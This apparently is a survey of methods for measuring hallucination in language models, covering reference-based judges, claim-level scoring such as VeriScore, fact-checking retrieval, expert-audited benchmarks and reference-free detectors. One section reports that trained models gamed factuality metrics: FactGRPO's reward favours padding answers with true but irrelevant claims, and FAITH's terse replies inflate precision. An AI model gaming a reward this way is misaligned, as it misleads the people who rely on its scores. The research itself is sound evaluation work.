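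$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff \exists\, c \in C : R \not\models c$$

and

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \exists\, c \in C : R \models \neg c \;\text{ or }\; \big(\text{verifiable}(c) \text{ and not } \text{true}(c)\big).$$

Under $y_{\text{faith}}$, an answer is a hallucination if it contains anything the reference does not support. Under $y_{\text{fact}}$, it is a hallucination only if some part contradicts the reference or gets a specific fact wrong, such as a date or name.

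Take the question "Who deposed the last emperor in the West?", with the stored answer "Odoacer".

| Model's answer | $y_{\text{faith}}$ | $y_{\text{fact}}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odoacer. | 0 | 0 |
| Theodoric. | 1 | 1 |
| Odoacer, in 467. | 1 | 1 |
| Odoacer, in 476. | 1 | 0 |

The criteria give different results only for the last answer, which is correct and adds something true that the reference lacks. This case is common because a reference answer is often just a name, and chatbots usually say more than that.

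Despite its name, $y_{\text{fact}}$ depends on the reference as well as on truth. Its first condition gives the reference priority, so if the stored answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer counts as hallucinating. The second condition is unclear about claims that nobody can settle. Valjakka and colleagues define $\text{true}(c)$ to mean that $c$ is judged correct under their protocol. No annotator could judge the added claim that Romulus ate figs that morning to be correct, so the formula would probably count it as a hallucination. But under the step-by-step procedure, annotators flagged an added detail only if they found it to be false, so they would not flag this one.

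### The Helsinki study's design

Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from the datasets TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question, giving 900 question-answer pairs.

One annotator labelled all 900 pairs according to $y_{\text{fact}}$, comparing each answer with the reference and then consulting Wikipedia and other web pages where necessary. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the pairs. They agreed on 271, or 90.3%, for a kappa of 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879). Agreement was lowest on the misconception questions, at 0.690.

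Seven language models then judged the answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and forbids outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt explains that "absent from reference" is not the same as "contradicted by reference" and sets out a series of yes-or-no questions. It supplies no web pages, so the judge has to rely on its parametric knowledge to decide whether an added date is right.

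The table shows results for Llama-3-8B's answers. The annotator had passed 166 of them and flagged 134. "Wrongly flagged" counts answers that the judge called hallucinated and the annotator did not, and "missed" counts the reverse.

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: kappa | Wrongly flagged / missed | Factual prompt: kappa | Wrongly flagged / missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 110 / 1 | 0.779 | 20 / 13 |
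| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 | 27 / 16 | 0.764 | 17 / 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 | 70 / 3 | 0.756 | 15 / 21 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 | 58 / 13 | 0.655 | 23 / 28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 | 52 / 14 | 0.591 | 23 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 96 / 12 | 0.483 | 42 / 35 |
| Llama-3-8B (judging itself) | 0.370 | 59 / 36 | 0.303 | 13 / 85 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged two-thirds of the answers that the annotator had passed. It flagged 144 of the 147 answers from Mistral-7B, which tend to be longer. Its kappa on those answers was 0.021 with this prompt and 0.619 with the factual-correctness prompt.

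GPT-5.4 followed the instruction to flag anything the reference did not support, so this evidence does not show that it is a bad judge. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed more with the annotator under the same prompt, apparently because it applied the rule less literally. Valjakka and colleagues note that these are errors only with respect to $y_{\text{fact}}$. They did not collect human labels for faithfulness, which might well have reversed the two judges' ranking.

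Llama-3-8B made the opposite error. Under the factual-correctness prompt, it missed 85 of the 134 hallucinations in its own answers and 117 of the 153 in Mistral-7B's. It had passed a check with six simple cases, including a true addition, so it could follow the rule when the facts were easy. The study does not establish the cause, but a small model may not know enough to recognize false details without evidence.

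### The source of the disagreement

The two prompts differ in layout as well as criterion, so the more elaborate instructions might have helped by themselves. To separate the effects, Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on all 900 answers with each of the four combinations of criterion and layout.

| Criterion | Layout | Kappa | Share of passed answers wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
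| Faithfulness | short | 0.409 | 53.3% |
| Faithfulness | structured | 0.305 | 63.5% |
| Factual correctness | short | 0.714 | 12.0% |
| Factual correctness | structured | 0.739 | 11.2% |

The layout made little difference under the factual criterion and worsened results under the other. The short factual prompt is a few lines long and mainly adds that information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true.

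In a second experiment, Valjakka and colleagues removed the additions instead of changing the prompt. They took the 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer, without rewording it. For "The River Yarra flows through which city?", the model kept Melbourne and deleted the remark that it is the capital of Victoria. After a human check excluded two failed deletions, the average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

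GPT-5-mini then judged both versions using the faithfulness prompt. It wrongly flagged 73 of the 138 original answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Additions therefore explain more than half of the false alarms on the original answers. However, 28 answers stayed flagged without their additions, and four were flagged only in their shortened form.

Checkers without a language model judge did worse. An entailment classifier tested whether the reference entailed the whole answer, and 98.3% to 99.4% of its errors were wrongly flagged answers. For the Llama-3-8B answers, it flagged 155 of the 166 that the annotator had passed. This is expected because a reference such as "Melbourne" entails almost nothing an answer might add about a river or a state. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference, tended to miss hallucinations instead. Even with a cutoff tuned on part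 of the human labels, its kappa was between 0.353 and 0.473.

Many published tests of hallucination detectors use such labels. Valjakka and colleagues list several that count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeds 0.3 or 0.5. The detectors are not given the reference answer, but a detector that correctly does not flag a true detail missing from the reference can still lose points because the label is wrong.

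### How far the short-answer results extend

Valjakka and colleagues write that all automatic methods agreed with the first annotator substantially less than the second annotator did. For the best judges, this depends on which model wrote the answers. On answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.779 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.764, both within the confidence interval for human agreement. On answers from Mistral-7B, their kappas of 0.619 and 0.706 fell outside the interval.

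Length probably matters more for essays. With the factual-correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Essays are many times longer than these answers, which were limited to 96 or 128 tokens, depending on the model. The limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers.

Part of this follows from the definition, under which a single false detail makes the whole answer a hallucination. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of true claims, independently of one another. When every claim is true, it will pass an answer with five claims 90% of the time but an essay with 50 claims only 36% of the time. Claim-by-claim scores avoid this problem because one mistake changes only one verdict.

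The main results also depend on one annotator's labels, and nobody recorded how often the annotators looked anything up. Both annotators passed an answer saying that ancient sculptors used a technique called "flesh-toning", although the reference says only that the statues were painted. A reader of the study can't tell whether either annotator checked that claim. All the questions were in English, and the answers came from three models that were already old.

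### Changing the score without changing the text

For longer answers, a comparison by Amatya and colleagues from October 2026 shows how much the other steps matter. They tested five methods of training language models to be more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. The original papers had each reported gains using their own model, data and measure. Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results for any of the five methods. They then applied all five to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results on biographies and on other instructions that ask for facts.

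They used VeriScore, which checks each claim against ten web search results. If it extracts $T$ claims and finds support for $S$, the precision is $P = S/T$. A model could get high precision by stating one safe fact and stopping, so the method also calculates

$$R_K = \min(1, S/K),$$

where $K$ is the number of supported claims that counts as enough. This is called recall, but it does not involve a list of things the answer should contain. Any supported claims will do. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R_K$.

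The table shows precision before and after a language model removed claims that were irrelevant to the prompt.

| Model | Claims per biography | Biographies | Biographies, filtered | Other instructions | Other instructions, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained base | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
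| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because it usually replies with a word or a brief sentence instead of writing a biography. It learned this from training on short questions with short stored answers. On the other instructions, most of its replies contained no claims, and the scoring rule gives such replies a precision of zero. Leaving them out raises its precision on those instructions from 10.1% to 78.1%.

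Among the models that write at length, FactGRPO has the highest precision on the other instructions before filtering and is tied for the lowest afterwards. These differences are not statistically significant, but FactGRPO's training goal does encourage padding answers with true but irrelevant claims. The main part of the reward is $S/(1+T)$ for an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $T$. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 25 earns 0.385, and adding one true but irrelevant claim raises this to 0.407. For every method except FAITH, between 36% and 46% of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims.

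Overall, no method was significantly better than the untrained model, apart from the effect of FAITH's brief replies and a gain of 0.017 in FactGRPO's filtered F1@K on biographies. This is weak evidence against the methods themselves. Amatya and colleagues trained one small model, once per method, and often with much less training than the original papers used. The evidence about the scoring is stronger, because they could score the same answers in several ways:

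- *Extraction.* Two runs of VeriScore on the same answer produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.
- *Evidence.* Checking the biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the order of the methods. The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.
- *Judging.* For short answers to TruthfulQA questions, replacing one language model judge with another changed up to a third of the labels.
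- *Combination.* $K$ is the median number of claims in the answers under comparison, so adding a talkative model to the comparison changes everyone's recall. This could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

Excluding the questions a model declines has a similar effect. On 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the base model declined 81.2% and got 18.1% of the rest right. FLAME declined 85.1% and got 21.5% of the rest right. FLAME looks more accurate, although it gave fewer correct answers in total, 32 instead of 34.

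### A human audit of the checker

Two of the authors also labelled 300 of the extracted claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Both judged that 24 of these were not claims. When the two agreed on a verdict, VeriScore matched it for 84% of the claims (kappa 0.65), while the two people matched each other for 78% (kappa 0.50). VeriScore's figure leaves out the claims on which the two people disagreed, which were probably harder, so it doesn't show that the program is a better judge than a person.

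The errors were very uneven. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Most of its mistakes were therefore supported claims that it called unsupported. If these rates hold for the base model's biographies, the reported precision of 35.1% corresponds to a true figure of about

$$0.351 \times 0.97 + 0.649 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57.$$

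This estimate is rough because the audit was small and the rates may differ between models and subjects. It still suggests that "35% supported" does not mean "65% false". The relevance filter was also much more reliable for the claims it kept (99% correct) than for those it removed (55% correct), so the filtered precision is too low as well.

### When the search finds the wrong pages

A checker can reject a supported claim because it misreads a page that supports the claim or because it never finds one. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes using four existing collections of claims. Most of the claims come from people, such as politicians, scientists and social media users, so the results apply only indirectly to essays by language models, although the search and judging steps are the same.

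AVeriTeC contains claims from the open web, SciFact contains scientific claims written by experts, ClimateCheck pairs social media posts with research abstracts, and ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia passages. Two of the systems, AIC CTU and Sanctuary, had placed first and second in a 2025 competition based on AVeriTeC. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| System | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
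| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | none | 27.9 | 33.4 | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Simple word-based classifier | none | 55.2 | 42.7 | 60.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 64.0 | 47.0 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | retrieved | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| AIC CTU | retrieved | 60.6 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 45.2 |
| Sanctuary | retrieved | 70.9 | 70.2 | 37.0 | 44.6 |

Sanctuary was right about 70% of the time on two collections and barely better than guessing on a third. On ClimateCheck, both competition systems scored lower than a classifier that uses only the words of the claim and no evidence. The classifier does well because the wording of a claim helps predict its label. For example, false claims may often have a mocking tone. A high score on such a collection is therefore weak evidence that a system can check facts.

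ClimateCheck is hard to search because its posts and abstracts use different language. For a post paraphrased as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast", a word-matching program retrieved an abstract about sea-surface temperature. Two Llama models were 14 to 22 points more accurate when Usmanova and colleagues gave them evidence chosen by human annotators instead of retrieved evidence.

They repeated the test with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on small samples.

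| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Pages from one search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Pages from up to two searches | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| The annotators' evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, the model judged 51 claims correctly without evidence and only 24 with the retrieved pages. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck even for a frontier model. The two commercial models in the Japanese benchmark performed well when given several pages, but those pages always included the deciding passage. A strong model therefore seems able to ignore irrelevant pages only if it also has the right one.

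The size of the drop may exaggerate the harm. The prompts for the Llama models include an instruction to answer "not enough information" if the evidence is insufficient. If the prompt for Claude did the same, a model that received useless pages and gave that answer would have followed its instructions and still got the claim wrong. The 81% without evidence may also be inflated, because the AVeriTeC claims have been public since 2023 and the model may have learned some of the verdicts in training. It would not have that advantage with a new essay about an obscure subject.

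AVeriTeC and ClimateFEVER also have a label for conflicting or selectively chosen evidence, which a checker would need for a claim about why Rome fell. Every system did badly on this label. The best F1 score for it on AVeriTeC was 0.22, and three of the systems that used evidence scored no higher than 0.11. The label covers both evidence that disagrees and evidence picked to favour one side, so human annotators may also have applied it inconsistently.

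Some of the remaining errors are matters of interpretation. In one example, a protein "modulates" inflammation in the abstract but "regulates" it in the claim. The stored label is "supports", while the system answered "not enough information". Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed a sample of 40 wrong verdicts of all kinds, and each attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable labels. Agreement between the two models was only 0.55 (kappa), and no person reviewed the sample, but Usmanova and colleagues reasonably advise against reading much into differences of less than five points.

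### Research reports and the limits of experts

The hardest texts to check are the long reports that language model agents now write after searching the web, often on specialist questions. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) want a checker to compare the claims in these reports with the wider literature. They argue that testing whether each cited source entails the sentence that cites it is not enough, because many sentences combine several sources and cite none, and a cited paper may itself be outdated, disputed or picked to suit the argument.

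Testing such a checker requires knowing which claims are true. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists who had each published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the area. Each specialist proposed six research questions, received a report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about. They then labelled 40 claims per report, selected for being important or likely to be wrong.

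A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these test claims were unsupported. The researchers made the unsupported claims by altering real sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or attributing a finding to the wrong paper. Checking these was much easier than checking an arbitrary claim, because the researchers only had to confirm that the change had introduced an error. The supported claims were narrow ones, such as a single statistic, that a language model and then a person had compared with the cited source.

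The experts knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

That figure is low, but it is not the accuracy to expect on ordinary claims. With four unsupported claims for every supported one, an expert who accepted every supported claim and caught 51% of the unsupported ones would score 60.8%. If the score only distinguishes supported from unsupported, someone who rejected every claim would score 80%. The result mainly suggests that specialists overlook many carefully planted errors in plausible text, even in their own field. This is worrying because the errors in a good report are likely to be of that kind.

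### Labels that can change

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues respond by letting models challenge the human labels. Their procedure, *audit-then-score*, keeps a label and a written justification for each claim:

1. A checking program labels the claims.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two justifications and keeps the better one.
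4. The program receives its score against the updated labels.

Accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over four rounds, with experts auditing challenges from increasingly capable programs. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as labellers working alone. This is plausible, because a mistake is easier to recognize once someone has pointed it out and supplied the evidence. But the rise alone doesn't prove it, because an expert who accepted every challenge would also have improved if the later programs were usually right.

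The resulting benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, labels each sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. Labeling whole sentences avoids extraction errors, and a sentence is inconclusive or contradictory if any part of it is. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also built a checker, DeepFact-Eval, which searches more thoroughly than SAFE or VeriScore. It reads the entire report for context, plans several searches, and summarizes the documents it finds. It then uses follow-up questions to look in each document for details the summary left out, and searches again if it still lacks enough evidence.

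DeepFact-Eval was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on the benchmark, and 14.3 points more accurate than a general research agent adapted for checking. Reading whole documents probably helps with claims that no single snippet can settle. But checking programs of this type also propose labels for the benchmark, so the labels are not fully independent of the systems being tested.

Labels published with their justifications are easier to correct than a bare "true" or "false", and each score refers to a particular version of the benchmark. But the audits cover only disagreements. If an expert and the program both miss that a claim reverses cause and effect, nobody challenges the label, and it stays wrong until a later program flags the error.

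## Checks that use no reference

A search can miss the page that settles a claim, and looking up every claim in a long answer takes time and money. Some researchers therefore try to detect false statements using only a language model. They compare several answers to the same prompt, ask the model about reworded versions of its answer, or examine the numbers it computes while writing. Each method measures something other than truth that researchers hope correlates with it.

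| Method | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Repeated sampling | how many other answers to the same prompt support a sentence |
| Semantic entropy | how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings |
| Rewording | whether the model accepts paraphrases of its answer and rejects denials of it |
| Activation classifier | how closely the model's internal state resembles its state on text that someone labelled false |

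### Comparing repeated answers

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, build on the idea that a model will usually repeat a fact it has learned, while invented details will vary. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more on each subject with random variation. For each sentence in the first passage, a language model judged whether each of the other 20 passages supported it. The sentence's score is essentially the share of passages that did not support it. If an essay dates the deposition of Romulus Augustulus to 467 and 15 of 20 further essays give another year or none, the score is 0.75.

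Annotators labelled 73% of the 1,908 sentences as at least partly inaccurate. The researchers measured detection by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs. Sampling scored 93.4%, compared with 73.0% for random flagging. Using the real Wikipedia paragraph instead of the samples scored almost the same, at 93.6%, but was better at identifying accurate sentences (73.1% against 67.1%).

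These results are dated. GPT-3 got most sentences wrong and made up some passages entirely, which made the errors easier to find. How well the method works also depends on the task. In *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025), one version's scores for whole texts correlated at 0.74 with the correct labels on the biographies, but at only 0.05 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. This may be because correct solutions can take different routes, so one solution may not support the steps in another.

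Essays have the same problem. If one essay on the fall of Rome discusses the lost African provinces and the other samples discuss civil war, a true sentence about Africa gets a bad score because the question allows several answers.

### Semantic entropy

Two answers can also differ in wording but agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The semantic entropy of a question $x$ is

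$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x),$$

where $c$ is a group and $P(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in it. If the model's probabilities are not available, the group's share of the samples can replace them.

Suppose a model answers "In what year did Odoacer depose Romulus?" ten times.

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share $p$ | $-p \ln p$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
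| 476 | "476", "In 476", "It was 476 AD" and three other wordings | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| 467 | "467", "The year was 467" | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 480 | "480" | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| 493 | "In 493" | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| All | ten answers | 1.0 | 1.09 |

The entropy is 1.09. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same, and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if they all meant different things. Without the grouping, ten different wordings of "476" would also score 2.30.

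The formula uses only the group sizes, so the entropy would still be 1.09 if six answers gave 467 and two gave 476, and it would be 0 if all ten gave 467. The score also applies to the question as a whole, so it doesn't identify which of the four years is wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from 2023 and five sets of questions. They report *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Entropy without grouping reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' internal states reached 0.687.

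Longer text requires extra steps, because a resampled sentence may be about a person's family when the original was about their profession. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims, 45 of them false, from 21 short biographies by GPT-4. A model then wrote six questions that each claim might answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average entropy over its questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true, but it took 2,700 additional answers. Most of the method's errors came from poorly aimed questions.

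Grouping can also wrongly separate compatible answers. When asked when a television service was launched, the model answered 1 October 1998 in some samples and only 1998 in others. The method put these answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

### Rewording the answer

Another test puts the same question in different ways and looks for contradictory replies. Yang and colleagues' MetaQA does this by rewording the model's answer. If the answer is "Odoacer deposed Romulus in 467", the model generates paraphrases such as "Romulus lost his throne to Odoacer in 467" and denials such as "Odoacer did not depose Romulus in 467". It then judges each version separately. Accepting a paraphrase or rejecting a denial scores 0, rejecting a paraphrase or accepting a denial scores 1, and "not sure" scores 0.5. MetaQA labels the answer a hallucination if the average score is 0.5 or more.

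The score measures how consistent the model's verdicts are with its answer. A model that consistently accepts the wrong year scores 0, the best possible score. A model that answers yes to everything scores 0.5 if there are equal numbers of paraphrases and denials, so MetaQA would flag all of its answers, including the true ones.

Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT on 1,582 questions, after adding missing correct answers to 238 of them. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, MetaQA found 50% of the wrong answers, and 70% of the answers it flagged were wrong. For SelfCheckGPT, the figures were 31% and 63%.

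The comparison may be unfair to SelfCheckGPT, which needs varied samples. The paper gives a *temperature* of 0.1 for all models, but also reports that SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5. At 0.1, a model chooses its most probable words almost every time. If the main comparison used that setting, the samples would have been nearly identical whether or not they were true.

### Classifiers on internal activations

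For each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict from these numbers whether the text is false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did this for long answers. Their simplest probe gives token $i$ the probability

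$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe is almost free to run, because the model computes the activations anyway, and it can flag a doubtful name or date as soon as it appears.

The probe gives each *entity*, such as a name, date or citation, the score of its highest-scoring token. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model's weights. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, a model from December 2024.

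| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with added weights | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes are clearly better on long text, but they still raise many false alarms. With a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the stronger probe catches 72% of the unsupported ones in long factual answers. In an essay with 90 correct entities and 10 wrong ones, it would flag about seven of the wrong ones and nine of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this performance insufficient for practical use. When they used a probe to make the model decline risky questions, it made meaningfully fewer errors but also gave only about half as many correct answers.

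The entity approach also misses many of the claims in an essay. In "Theodoric deposed Romulus in 476", both people and the year are real, and only the relation between them is wrong. The claim that Rome fell because it lost Africa names only real places, so a checker has no entity to mark as invented.

### Long text and new subjects

A probe trained on short answers only partly learns to check long ones. On long answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues' probes scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC when trained only on short trivia answers than when trained on long answers. For probes trained on long answers and tested on short ones, the loss was under 0.05.

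Results on new subjects vary more. The probes were not trained on the medical questions in the table, yet their scores did not fall. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that scores did fall for classifiers that use a small set of individual neurons. They trained a classifier in each of six areas for five models with 3 to 8 billion weights, then tested every classifier in every area. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the training area and 0.563 in the others, which is close to guessing. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, also built probes that did well on one benchmark but did not carry over to others.

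Vaddi and Vaddi count any wrong answer as a hallucination, and their areas include trivia, the tone of financial news, moral judgements and security flaws in code. Their classifiers were therefore tested on a new kind of task as well as a new subject. Obeso and colleagues instead trained on long answers about many subjects and tested on more long answers. An essay on an unfamiliar period of history is probably closer to what they tested, but neither study included one. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition for detectors of false answers in Arabic, has separate tests for new questions and for models absent from the training data.

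### Errors that the model repeats

The main objection to these methods is that consistency and confidence show what a model tends to say, rather than whether it is true. A model that has learned the myth that Roman diners vomited in a vomitorium may repeat it in all 20 samples, accept every paraphrase and give the words a high probability, so the false claim would pass these checks.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They call an error *self-consistent* if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same as that answer. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on unstable ones, using four models from 2024 and two sets of questions. The table shows the range of AUROC values.

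| Method | Self-consistent errors | Unstable errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes on two models' activations | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails partly because the researchers selected these errors for having samples that agree. The drop for the other methods is more informative, since none of them compares samples.

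Rewording sometimes exposes an error that sampling misses. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model gave much the same false answer to a legal question in nearly every sample, so SelfCheckGPT gave it a hallucination score of only 0.1. MetaQA gave it 1.0 because the model confirmed none of the reworded versions. Both methods still caught a smaller share of wrong answers to questions that invite misconceptions than to questions that combine several facts. With GPT-4o, MetaQA found 46% of the wrong answers to the first kind and 58% to the second, while SelfCheckGPT found 22% and 47%.

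Farquhar and colleagues accept the objection. They designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and say that it does not guarantee factual correctness. But they reply that confabulations make up a large part of the errors. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, a typical confabulation that sampling would catch without anyone knowing the right date. The average AUROC of 0.790 supports their reply, because the test counted every wrong answer, including those that semantic entropy was not designed to detect.

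The reply may become weaker as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer unstable errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this pattern holds, sampling would miss a growing share of the remaining errors. However, they sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and more random sampling might have made some of the self-consistent errors look unstable.

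A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one, which is why combining probes on the two models improved the results. A second model would help less with a popular story such as the vomitorium, which probably appears many times in both models' training data.

Another check is to ask a strong model whether an answer contains factual errors. In an October 2026 test by Liu, Xue and colleagues, gpt-6-sol looked for factual contradictions in other models' answers without using web pages. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on answers with and without such errors, was 81.6%. Its stated probabilities were overconfident, so they are a poor guide to which verdicts need checking. The test also doesn't show how well the model would recognize its own repeated errors.

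Probes could avoid the objection if a model represents a statement as false internally while still writing it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether probes detect truth or what the user expects to read. One test prompts Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, which makes false statements the expected ones. Probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on this test and on lies that flatter the user. A probe trained on all the types, including these lies, did well on all of them. The activations therefore contain usable information about truth, but what a probe extracts depends on its training examples.

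### Who labels the training examples

Most probes learn from statements already labelled true or false. Obeso and colleagues needed labels for thousands of long answers, so they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each entity. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

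The same procedure produced the labels for testing the probes on long answers. An AUROC of 0.90 therefore measures how well a probe predicts Claude's verdicts, some of which are wrong. The probe looks nothing up when it runs, but its training depended on web pages and a language model's reading of them.

What a probe detects also depends on how its training labels treat unverifiable claims. Obeso and colleagues had Claude label entities as "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information", and counted the last two as hallucinated. A probe trained on these labels learns to treat a detail that nobody can check, such as the figs Romulus ate, like a false one.

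Some probes don't need labels for training. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) lists two, CCS and HaloScope. Sampling and semantic entropy also produce scores without labelled examples. But developers still need answers known to be true or false to measure each method's accuracy and choose a cutoff. They can get such labels for the year of the deposition, but not for the disputed claim that Rome fell because it lost the African provinces.
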